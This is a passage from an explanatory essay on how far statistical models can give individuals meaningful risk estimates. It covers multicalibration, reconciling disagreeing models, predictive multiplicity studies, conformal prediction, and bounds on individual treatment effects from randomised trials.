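Correcting the women with diabetes made the average for smokers wrong again, because 50 women belong to both groups. Corrections can't keep undoing earlier ones forever, because each one lowers the average squared error, as the last column shows. Suppose a group contains a share μ of the population, and its actual rate exceeds its average prediction by Δ. If we add Δ to every prediction in the group, the squared error for each person changes by 2Δ(f − y) + Δ², where f is the old prediction and y is the outcome (1 or 0). The average of f − y in the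 group is −Δ, so the average change is −2Δ² + Δ², or −Δ². The average squared error over the whole population therefore falls by exactly μΔ². For the first correction in the table, that is 0.2 × 0.08², or 0.00128.

The error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If every group we correct contains at least 20 per cent of the women and its prediction is off by at least one percentage point, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.00002. The error started at 0.0784, so there could be at most 3,920 corrections, and we needed three.

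The original definition is stricter than this example. Within each group, it also requires each prediction to match the actual rate among the people who received it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that part of the requirement. They also show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Computing time is a bigger difficulty, because in general the algorithm has to search through all the groups. Each group must also be large enough to measure. If the only recorded fact about people is that they belong to the poor community, no algorithm can find the members who would repay.

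### Comparing real outcomes with simulated ones

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from a model's probabilities. For a patient, the real file contains the outcome that actually followed. The simulated file is the same except that its outcome is drawn at random, using the model's probability for that patient. The model is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests, if every test gives a positive result almost equally often on real and simulated files.

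One possible test is whether the file belongs to a smoker who had an event. In the table above, 2.8 per cent of the real files do, but only 1.2 per cent of files simulated from the starting model do. After the last correction, the simulated share is also 2.8 per cent.

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a model's predictions of five-year survival, and distinguish four levels of access to the model. The board might see only patients and outcomes. It might also see the model's prediction for each patient on file, be able to request predictions for any patient, or have the full program code. At the second level, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The third and fourth levels are more demanding. Under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard, a model may have to be far more complex than the tests to pass. Dwork and colleagues take this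 as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the risk tools that courts use, instead of giving them only a list of past predictions.

A model can pass every feasible test and still give every person the wrong probability. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient calculation can tell them apart. A model that gives everyone a probability of one half would then pass. In that sense it is the best model anyone could build, even though each patient's true probability of survival is either zero or one.

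### Why two models need not keep disagreeing about many people

Multicalibrated models can still disagree, as in Alfred's case. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein noticed that when two models disagree about many people, the disagreement defines a new group to check.

Suppose two models differ by more than 5 percentage points on 2,000 of 10,000 new records. We separate these 2,000 people according to which model gives the higher risk, because in the combined group a model's overestimates and underestimates could cancel out, and both models might have the right average. Say model 1 gives the higher risk for 1,200 people, with an average of 15 per cent compared with model 2's 7 per cent. At most one of these averages can match the group's actual rate. If 96 of the 1,200 people had the event, the rate is 8 per cent and model 1 is 7 points too high. If the rate were 11 per cent, both models would be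 off by 4 points.

We then subtract 7 percentage points from model 1's predictions for these 1,200 people, which lowers its average squared error by 0.12 × 0.07², or about 0.0006. If the models still disagree about many people, we repeat the process.

In general, suppose two models differ by more than ε on at least a share α of the population.

1. At least one of the two sets, where model 1 is higher or where model 2 is higher, contains a share of at least α/2.
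2. The models' average predictions in that set differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is at least ε/2 away from the actual rate.
3. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8.
4. Errors can't be negative, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α.

Roth and colleagues round each correction slightly, which halves the guaranteed gain to αε²/16. If the two models start with squared errors B₁ and B₂, the process takes at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds.

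Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people, but then at least one of them can be improved. In practice, developers usually choose the best model of a certain kind, such as decision trees of limited depth, and a corrected model may no longer be of that kind. The corrections require records that were not used to build either model. The number of records needed does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many features they use. Roth and colleagues say the result would hold even if the features included the position of every molecule in a person's body.

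Roth and Tolbert suppose that both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and that we want 95 per cent confidence that they will agree to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of cases. Leaving out constant factors, they arrive at 800 rounds and about 34,000 records. The explicit formula above gives up to 25,600 rounds for the same tolerances. The 2023 paper also has a sampling theorem that includes its constants, but it rests on a simpler argument that does not use the models' low starting error. With the same tolerances and confidence, it requires roughly a billion records to guarantee that the models disagree on less than 10 per cent of people.

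Those are worst cases, and the method converges much faster on real data. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on five standard datasets on subjects such as credit, income and reoffending. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. The measured disagreement nearly always fell to zero.

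However, they counted two predictions as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 percentage points. By that standard, risks of 8 and 27 per cent count as agreeing. Even the 5-point tolerance in Roth and Tolbert's illustration is too wide for Ruth, because the US guideline recommends treatment at a risk of 5 per cent or more. If one model gives her 8 per cent and another 3.5 per cent, their predictions are within 5 points of each other but lead to opposite advice. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the method so that the models' predictions must also lead to the same decision.

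Two models can also agree and both be wrong, as Roth and colleagues stress. If both give every woman 8.5 per cent, there is nothing to reconcile until a better third model disagrees with them. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a set of models, two at a time, the result depended on the order. On one dataset of incomes, the final squared error was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another. So a person's probability can depend on which models somebody happened to build and compare.

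### The person the models still disagree about

Suppose two reconciled models agree to within one percentage point for 99 per cent of people, and Kasey is in the remaining 1 per cent. He wants to know that his own prediction is not arbitrary, and the models' agreement about nearly everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues raise this objection themselves and credit it to the philosopher Konstantin Genin.

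They admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. An institution can therefore treat these people differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever of the two predictions is better for the person. More data can reduce the share of people like Kasey, but no finite amount can reduce it to zero.

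These policies are sensible for an institution, and practical because comparing the two models shows who needs extra attention. Using the more favourable prediction works well when it is clear what the person wants, as with parole or a loan. It doesn't help Ruth decide whether to take a pill, because neither a high nor a low estimate is more favourable to her. A panel might learn something about Kasey that was not in the models' data. If it has only the same facts, it can't observe his probability either, and Dawid warns that confident clinical judgments can be far from valid.

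The objection also applies to the other 99 per cent. The two models agree about them, but nobody has measured their individual probabilities either. The guarantee weakens quickly as groups get smaller. According to a corollary by Roth and colleagues, the average predictions of two reconciled models can differ by at most α/μ + ε within a group that makes up a share μ of the population. With the tolerances α and ε both at 0.01, that limit is 6 percentage points for a fifth of the population. For 1 per cent of the population it is 101 points, which is more than any two probabilities can differ.

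Roth and colleagues also propose letting people challenge a model after its release. A challenger names a group, and if the group is large enough and its average prediction is far enough from the actual rate, the model has to change. Ruth could object on behalf of women with a family history of early heart attack, but not on behalf of herself alone, because a group of one is too small.

### Whether there is a true value to find

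Everything so far is compatible with people having true individual probabilities that we can't observe. Roth and colleagues use such values in their mathematics, although they allow that all of them might be 0 or 1. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (September 2026), Benedikt Höltgen argues that there are no such values to approximate. According to Höltgen, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a limited description and then uses some rule to turn that description into a number.

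Even the odds in a casino fit this account. We give each number on a roulette wheel the same chance because we describe the wheel as symmetrical and ignore how the ball is moving. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than those odds. The equal odds came from our description of the wheel, which left out information that a better method could use.

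Angelina Jolie's 87 per cent also came from a method, apparently a table of how often women with her mutation develop breast cancer. Dawid had asked whether she was right to treat that figure as her own risk. Höltgen thinks she was, as long as we understand that the risk depends on the description of her and the table. Other doctors could have described her differently, or used the same description with a different table.

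Some methods still give better probabilities than others, because they are better calibrated. Höltgen shows that a good record on a large sample is evidence of calibration in the population the sample came from. If a method's predictions are on average 20 percentage points too high across a population, at most 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 people would show an average error below 5 points. Höltgen also accepts that calibration is not enough, since a method that predicts the base rate for everyone can be calibrated, and wants predictions to distinguish between cases as well.

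The reconciliation procedure works equally well on this view, because each step uses only predictions and counted outcomes. Roth and Tolbert say that the corrections "march towards truth", whereas Höltgen could say only that they produce a more accurate method. The second description seems safer because, as the rain example shows, we can't check whether a prediction has moved closer to a day's true probability.

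The account is less helpful when two methods disagree about Kasey. An insurer may want the method that is calibrated over all its customers, because it needs the total to be right. Kasey would like one that is calibrated on people who closely resemble him, but there may be too few of them to check.

Höltgen concedes part of this. He thinks we should evaluate policies rather than single decisions, and that someone who makes only a few grave choices, such as how to treat breast cancer, can't count on the probabilities being calibrated over so few decisions. A method's good record still gives some reason to expect a small error next time, but he suggests being more risk-averse in such cases than in small, recurring decisions.

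## How far equally good models disagree about the same person

Ruth's doctor sees the figure from one risk calculator, but not the figures that equally accurate calculators would have given her. Models that are equally accurate overall can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. The reconciliation theorem limits how many people two models can disagree about after the models have been corrected. Several recent studies have measured how much uncorrected models disagree, and one tested whether the disagreement changes what happens to people.

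### Chance and three kinds of ignorance

Barreñada and colleagues first separate chance, which makes outcomes differ among patients with the same recorded features, from ignorance of what the best possible model would be. They divide this ignorance into three kinds.

Estimation uncertainty comes from having too few records. A second sample of 400 patients from the same hospital would produce a slightly different model. Model uncertainty comes from choices another developer might have made differently, such as whether to use regression or decision trees. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences in measurement and population, for instance when two hospitals define tumour size differently or see patients at different stages of a disease.

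PREVENT draws on millions of records, so a shortage of data is probably a minor problem for Ruth. The other two kinds remain, and an ordinary confidence interval leaves them out because it takes the model, the measurements and the population as given. The line between chance and ignorance also depends on which features we record. Before the artery scan, it looked like pure chance that A had a heart attack and C did not.

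### The ovarian cancer study

Barreñada and colleagues then measured all three kinds for a real decision, whether to refer a woman with a suspicious ovarian tumour to a specialist cancer surgeon. They set aside 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, as a fixed test set. Their models used six features, including age, tumour size and the blood level of the protein CA125.

They combined 33 ways of modelling, six ways of handling measurements and missing values, and training data from three hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which gave 594 recipes. They trained each recipe on 100 random samples at each of three sample sizes (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients), which gave 59,400 models per size. No hospital had enough patients for the two larger sample sizes, so most of this work used artificial records that imitate about 1,000 real ones from each hospital. A repeat with real records and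 samples of 400 gave the same average spread.

Each test patient therefore had 59,400 estimated risks at each sample size. The table shows the width of the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of a patient's estimates, averaged over the 100 patients, in percentage points. (A random forest is a model that averages many decision trees.)

| What varied between the models | 400 training cases | 10,000 training cases |
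|---|---|---|
| Random sample only, regression | 22 | 4 |
| Random sample only, random forest | 26 | 17 |
| Modelling choices | 22 | 18 |
| Measurement and missing data, regression | 11 | 9 |
| Hospital, regression | 15 | 11 |
| Everything | 46 | 39 |

More data nearly removed the effect of random sampling on the regression model, but barely reduced variation from other sources. The same pattern appeared in referral decisions, using the common threshold of a 10 per cent risk or more. When only the random sample varied, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a patient fell from 6 to 1 per cent as the samples grew. When everything varied, it fell from 12 to 11 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an average AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it) of 0.92 or 0.93 throughout.

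But the 39 points overstate the disagreement between equally good models. With 10,000 training cases, the AUROC of individual models ran from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were worse than referring everybody. Some recipes split continuous measurements at the median, which statisticians advise against, and one way of filling in missing CA125 values used the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The 27 regression recipes that differed only in modelling choices are a fairer comparison. Their AUROCs ran from 0.89 to 0.93, and all were useful for decisions. Their estimates still spread over 11 points for the average patient and 44 points for one patient, which is a lot when doctors act at a risk of 10 per cent. Barreñada and colleagues think they underestimated the full uncertainty, partly because they never varied the six features.

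They nevertheless defend such models because of how they measure usefulness. A doctor who refers patients at a 10 per cent risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary referrals to catch one cancer, so the score adds one point for each cancer caught and subtracts one-ninth of a point for each unnecessary referral. Of the 100 test patients, 49 had cancer. Referring everybody scores 49 − 51/9, or about 43.3, and perfect referral scores 49. With 10,000 training cases, the median model closed 18 per cent of that gap. This is as good as sparing nine of the 51 women with benign tumours a referral without missing any cancer, but two models that achieve it can spare different women.

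So a hospital has good reason to use either model. That reason is weaker for a patient the two models disagree about, because the average gain may come entirely from other patients. Barreñada and colleagues accept that one model may recommend treatment where an equally useful one does not. They want doctors to discuss this uncertainty with patients and to use the model to inform the decision, not to make it.

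### Less disagreement about reoffending

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that models can agree much more than their accuracy alone requires. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. They used data from about 17,500 past releases to build simple scoring rules, which add up points for each feature, and collected 78 that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between demographic groups. They compared these models' yes-or-no predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

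Equally accurate models can still disagree about many people. Suppose ten models each misclassify 30 per cent of people. If they all misclassify the same people, they always agree. If the errors are spread evenly, three models are wrong about each person and seven are right, so 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of models disagree, and the average agreement is 53 per cent. Singh and Castillo prove that, for any number of models, an even spread gives the lowest average agreement. For 78 models that each misclassify 35 per cent of people, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring rules, their formula gives a minimum of 54 per cent.

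The actual figure was 91 per cent, and all 78 models agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. The models weighted the features quite differently but mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

The two studies' results are closer than they first appear. If an average of 11 per cent of models go against the majority, two models picked at random give opposite advice for between 11 and 20 per cent of patients. In Catalonia the figure was 9 per cent. Singh and Castillo trained every model on the same records, so their result leaves out disagreement caused by differences in sampling, measurement and population. They allowed only models in which progress in rehabilitation never raised a score, which ruled out some that would have disagreed. They note that acceptable models their search missed might still reverse a particular person's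 prediction.

For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo tested a policy of giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and argue that prisoners have difficulty challenging a score when they can't see the alternatives. Of every 1,000 people released, about 290 return to prison. A single scoring rule wrongly labelled about 305 of the 1,000 as likely to return and missed about 49 of the 290 who did. The lowest-score policy wrongly labelled about 197 and missed about 90. The current version of RisCanvi misses far more, about 84 per cent of those who return.

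Part of this success comes from the setting, because most people do not return to prison, and the training data lacked people released recently who had stayed out, since nobody could yet confirm that they would not return. Both facts favour any change that lowers scores, including a higher cut-off on a single model. The policy also depends on how many models somebody collects, since each additional model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

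### Whether the choice of model changes the decision

A doctor or an official may look at a score and then decide on other grounds. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this happens at a selective American university with 19,545 applications. They trained two models to predict admission, one on applicants from the previous year and the other on applicants from the previous two years. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. Staff saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

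The models were similarly accurate, but their scores differed for 73.2 per cent of applicants. Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 points, so the result is compatible with no effect. The effect also did not grow steadily with the difference between the scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when staff saw the lower score, so an effect of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Also, almost half of the disagreements were by a single step on the scale.

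The experiment doesn't show why the choice of score mattered little. Staff may have given any score little weight, or relied on the scores but ignored small differences. The university used the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, never as a threshold. But for a doctor who applies the statin guideline's threshold, even a small difference between models can matter.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) want a model's users to see when comparable models disagree about a person. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, to document their accuracy for "specific persons". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes meeting this requirement with a conflict ratio, the share of comparable models that go against the majority prediction for a person. The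 ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Users could then send cases with a high ratio to a human.

Developers can't train every possible model, so Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest training a few hundred on resampled data with varied settings. On one dataset about reoffending, 500 decision trees trained this way gave conflicting predictions for 48 per cent of people. In a complete list of more than two million comparable trees, the figure was 52 per cent. A ratio of zero can therefore mean that nobody trained a model that would have disagreed.

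The legal argument is open to challenge because the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer might comply by giving figures for groups. The ratio also ignores the size of a disagreement. With a threshold of 5 per cent, models that give Ruth 4.9 and 5.1 per cent are in conflict, while models that give her 6 and 30 per cent are not. The ratio does not separate ignorance from chance either. In one of the paper's simulations, half the cases have outcomes as random as a coin toss. The correct ratio for those cases is 0.5, but a human reviewer could not predict their outcomes any better than the models.

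### Intervals that are right on average

Another way to express uncertainty is to give each person a range. Conformal prediction produces such ranges from any model, with a guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version works as follows, with invented numbers.

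1. Train a model on some of the records and keep back 99 patients.
2. Predict the outcome for each of the 99 and note the size of each error.
3. Put the errors in order and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 6 mmHg, the unit for blood pressure.
4. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, report a range from 6 to 18.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99, and if so, the range contains her outcome. A bad model makes the errors larger and the range wider, but the range still has a 95 per cent chance of containing her outcome.

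However, the guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 4 per cent of patients are under 25 and the range is wrong for all of them. If it is right for 99 per cent of the rest, it is still right for 95 per cent overall. A 20-year-old patient would want a guarantee that holds for people with her features, which statisticians call conditional coverage.

Barber and colleagues, building on earlier proofs by other statisticians, explain why no method can provide this without further assumptions. A tiny region of feature profiles around the patient's own might contain only one person in ten million. With 10,000 records, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody in the data falls in it. The drug might lower blood pressure by about 12 mmHg in that region, as it does elsewhere, or have a very different effect, and the data would almost certainly look the same. A method that guarantees 95 per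 cent coverage for every profile, whatever the true effects are, must allow for both possibilities. Since the effect in that region could be of any size, the range has to be infinitely wide on average.

The proof does not apply to a profile that many people share exactly, because we can collect data on that profile. It also does not apply if we assume that similar people have similar outcomes. That assumption is often sensible, but the guarantee then depends on it being true.

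A weaker guarantee is almost as hard to achieve. Suppose we want 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, however the group is defined. A crude solution is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5 per cent of everybody. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5 per cent, of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

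We can get useful ranges if we name a limited set of groups in advance, much as multicalibration does. A doctor could follow the steps above separately for patients under 25, so that the range reflects the prediction errors for that group. The group must still be large enough, because with fewer than 19 of its patients kept back, the steps give an infinite range at 95 per cent coverage.

Conformal prediction helps less with Ruth's original question, because a heart attack either happens or doesn't. If 8 per cent of women like her have one, the prediction "no heart attack" is right for 92 per cent of them, so a method that aims for 90 per cent coverage can give every woman that answer. Ruth would prefer a range for the risk itself, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome at a given profile, which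 is the risk when the outcome is yes or no. A range for a treatment's effect on one person is even harder to produce, because nobody observes that effect.

### When the next patients come from somewhere else

Conformal prediction also assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, examined how a model's accuracy changes when this assumption fails. They used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients, and tried to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. The models had 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests.

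The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients in remission whom the model identified correctly and the share of other patients it identified correctly. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
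| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| On one trial after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The largest drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, happened within a single trial, so these models were never very good at predicting outcomes for new patients. The further drop to 0.54 came from applying them to another trial, and pooling four trials did not prevent it. All the trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data, so ordinary clinics would probably differ from one another more than these trials did.

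Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The diagnosis of schizophrenia may cover patients who are too different from one another. The trials may have lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on features such as how a trial recruited patients, whose effects a model trained on that trial can't learn because they are the same for everyone in it. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, although the models showed little sign of transferring even between the most similar trials.

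Later results are more encouraging. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports models trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. When the researchers tested each model on the other group, balanced accuracy for remission was between 63.5 and 65.7 per cent. These models predicted outcomes after three months instead of four weeks, which may partly explain the better results. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* describes models that predict which people at high risk will develop psychosis. They did better than chance on an independent dataset but worse than on their original dataset, and most were poor at identifying the people who became ill.

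So a model can stay accurate for new patients, but its accuracy on the data used to build it is poor evidence that it will. Its accuracy can depend as much on the treatment as on the place. A systematic review, *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, describes a study in which models trained on patients taking one antidepressant, escitalopram, explained almost none of the variation in outcomes among patients taking another, nortriptyline, and vice versa.

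## What a randomised trial can reveal about one person's response

To find out which of two treatments works better, researchers need groups of patients who are alike except for the treatment they receive. A randomised trial creates such groups by assigning treatments at random, so any other differences between the groups, such as in age or health, are due to chance. With enough patients, each group's recovery rate estimates what the rate would have been if everyone in the trial had received that group's treatment.

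Each patient in a randomised trial is in only one group. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we can observe a person's outcome with the treatment or without it, but never both. A trial with a million patients would give very precise recovery rates for both groups, but one outcome would still be missing for every patient. A trial can therefore show how outcomes are distributed with and without the treatment, but not how the two outcomes pair up within a person.

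### Four types of patient

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider a treatment with which 49 per cent of patients recover, compared with 21 per cent without it. They assume that the trial is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The treatment raises the recovery rate by 28 percentage points. It might do this by helping 28 patients in 100 and making no difference to the other 72, or by helping 49 and stopping 21 others from recovering.

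To see why, we can sort 100 patients by their two potential outcomes. Let t be the number who would recover either way.

| | Would recover untreated | Would not recover untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover if treated | Always recover: t | Helped: 49 − t | 49 |
| Would not recover if treated | Hurt: 21 − t | Never recover: 30 + t | 51 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The trial gives the totals but not t. No entry can be negative, so t is between 0 and 21. The treatment therefore helps between 28 and 49 patients in 100 and hurts between 0 and 21. The number helped is always 28 more than the number hurt. Here are three of the possibilities.

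| Patients in 100 | Nobody hurt | Outcomes independent | As many hurt as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recover | 21 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Helped | 28 | 38.7 | 49 |
| Hurt | 0 | 10.7 | 21 |
| Never recover | 51 | 40.3 | 30 |
| Recover if all take the treatment | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Recover if none take it | 21 | 21 | 21 |

In the middle column, whether a patient would recover if treated is independent of whether they would recover untreated. All three columns lead to the same trial results, so no trial of this kind can distinguish between them, however large it is. Yet a patient would probably want to know which is correct, because in the first column the treatment harms no one, while in the last it prevents a fifth of patients from recovering.

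In general, if a share p recover with the treatment and a share q without it, the share helped is at least p − q (or zero, if negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. The share hurt is at least q − p (or zero, if negative) and at most the smaller of q and 1 − p. Suppose again that a statin lowers the ten-year risk for women like Ruth from 8 to 6 per cent. Then it prevents a heart attack or stroke in between 2 and 8 women in 100, and causes one in between 0 and 6. It makes no difference for at least 86.

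### An interval that does not shrink

A 95 per cent prediction interval for the individual treatment effect is a range with at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the effect on one person. When the outcome is recovery or no recovery, the effect can only be −1 (hurt), 0 (no difference) or 1 (helped). Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, prove that if the recovery rates with and without treatment are both between 5 and 95 per cent, the only valid interval runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible value, so the patient learns nothing from it.

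The proof uses the bounds. An interval that leaves out −1 is wrong for every patient the treatment hurts, so it is valid only if we can be sure that the treatment hurts no more than 5 per cent of patients. A patient whom the treatment hurts would recover untreated but not if treated. The share hurt can therefore be as large as the share who would recover untreated or the share who would not recover if treated, whichever is smaller. If both recovery rates are between 5 and 95 per cent, both of these shares are above 5 per cent, so the treatment could hurt more than 5 per cent of patients and the interval must include −1. The same argument for benefit shows that it must also include 1.

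In Dawid and Senn's example, the treatment could hurt up to 21 per cent of people and help up to 49 per cent. Among women like Ruth, it could hurt up to 6 per cent and help up to 8 per cent. Both limits are just above 5 per cent, so her interval also runs from harm to benefit.

The confidence interval for the average treatment effect, by contrast, narrows as the trial grows. With 100 patients in each group and recovery rates of 49 and 21 per cent, it runs from about 15 to 41 percentage points. With 10,000 in each group it runs from 26.7 to 29.3, and with a million from 27.9 to 28.1. More data bring us closer to the average effect because it is a single number for the whole population, but individual effects vary, and more data don't reveal which patient has which effect.

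We can learn more from a trial when a recovery rate falls outside the 5 to 95 per cent range. If fewer than 5 per cent of patients recover untreated, the treatment can hurt fewer than 5 per cent, so an interval from 0 to 1 is valid. The interval can be narrower still when the outcome is very rare. In the statin decision aid that Fuller discusses, 3 patients in 100 have a heart attack without the drug and 2 in 100 with it. The drug can make a difference to at most 5 patients in 100, so the single value 0 is a valid 95 per cent interval.

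Zhang and Richardson simulate a similar case, with 50,000 patients and a treatment that cures 3 per cent and hurts 1 per cent. The confidence interval for the average effect runs from 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points, so the treatment works on average. But the prediction interval for one patient contains only 0. Both results can be right, because a treatment can have no effect on 95 per cent of people and still have an average effect above zero. The prediction interval is not a reason to refuse the drug, because it leaves out what happens to the remaining 5 per cent, and a small chance of avoiding a heart attack may well be worth a daily pill.

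### What narrows the bounds

Suppose a blood test divides the patients in Dawid and Senn's example into two equal groups. Among those who test positive, 98 per cent recover with the treatment and 2 per cent without it. Among those who test negative, nobody recovers with the treatment and 40 per cent recover without it. The overall recovery rates are still 49 and 21 per cent, but the treatment must help at least 96 per cent of the first group and hurt 40 per cent of the second. It therefore helps between 48 and 49 per cent of all patients and hurts between 20 and 21 per cent. Dawid and Senn point out that these tighter bounds apply even to a patient who has not taken the test.

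Few features are this informative. The overall bounds narrow only if, on average, the treatment helps some groups and harms others, or if the two recovery rates add up to more than 100 per cent in some groups and less in others.

Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, describe two ways to estimate effects that depend on how a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related. One is to record every variable that could make a treated patient's outcome better or worse than an untreated patient's, though they note that some of these, such as genetic factors, may be unmeasured or unknown. The other is to assume that the two outcomes are independent among people with the same features. They consider this unlikely, and one reason to doubt it is that a frail patient may do badly with or without treatment.

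Knowing an extra feature of a patient can also widen the interval. In a hypothetical trial by Zhang and Richardson, each arm has 4,000 patients with a certain feature, of whom 95 per cent recover if treated and 5 per cent if not. At least 90 per cent must be of the helped type, so the single value 1 is a valid 90 per cent interval. Of the 4,000, 1,000 also have a second feature, and 80 per cent of them recover if treated and 20 per cent if not. For a patient with both features, the interval runs from −1 to 1.

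The first interval was narrow because the other 3,000 patients all recovered if treated and none recovered if untreated. Each interval is valid for its own group. This is the reference class problem again, but here the more specific class gives the less certain answer.

Records of ordinary care can add information that a trial lacks, because outside a trial patients usually get the treatment they or their doctors want. Dawid and Senn analyse an example by Scott Mueller and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the trial finds that 49 per cent of patients recover with the treatment and 21 per cent without it, for both women and men. In ordinary care, 70 per cent of each sex choose the treatment.

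| Patients in 100 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the treatment and recover | 19 | 49 |
| Choose the treatment and do not recover | 51 | 21 |
| Decline it and recover | 21 | 21 |
| Decline it and do not recover | 9 | 9 |
| Helped, when we add the trial | 28 | 49 |
| Hurt, when we add the trial | 0 | 21 |

According to the trial, 21 men in 100 would recover if none of them took the treatment, and 49 would recover if all of them did. The men who decline the treatment and recover make up all 21, so none of the men who choose it would recover without it. The men who choose it and recover make up all 49, so none of the men who decline it would recover with it. The treatment therefore helps the 49 who choose it and recover, and it would hurt the 21 who decline it and recover.

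None of the women who choose the treatment would recover without it, so it can't hurt them. If every woman took it, 51 in 100 would not recover. All 51 are women who choose it, so every woman who declines it would recover with it, and it can't hurt those women either. The same trial results are therefore consistent with no harm among women and the greatest possible harm among men.

The answers here are exact because the numbers are at the limit of what is possible. If 22 men in 100 had declined the treatment and recovered, they would exceed the trial's total of 21, and the two sets of records would contradict each other, perhaps because they covered different kinds of men. Less extreme numbers narrow the bounds without giving an exact answer. In another of Dawid and Senn's examples, the treatment helps between 28 and 40 per cent and hurts between 0 and 12 per cent.

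Dawid and Senn doubt that the method would work in practice, because it requires the trial and the ordinary records to cover similar people with similar preferences. Even trials with nearly identical designs can fail to do this. They cite the two parts of the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, in which patients differed at the start and those who took the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different outcomes. They also argue that it would be better to learn the preference of the patient who needs treatment. In the men's example, a doctor could ask. If only the men who wanted the treatment took it, 70 per cent of the men would recover, compared with 49 per cent if all the men took it.

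Researchers can also assume that the treatment hurts nobody. In the original example, t is then 21, and the treatment helps exactly 28 per cent of people. A trial can refute this assumption if some group does worse with the treatment, but the recovery rates of 49 and 21 per cent can't confirm it. Support for it has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works. For statins, that knowledge counts against the assumption, because statins can cause bleeding strokes.

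An N-of-1 trial also provides some evidence about how the outcomes pair up, provided that the condition returns and the person's response is stable.

### What conformal intervals for effects deliver

Conformal prediction can give a range for a treatment's effect as well as for an outcome. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) distinguishes patients who took part in a study from new patients.

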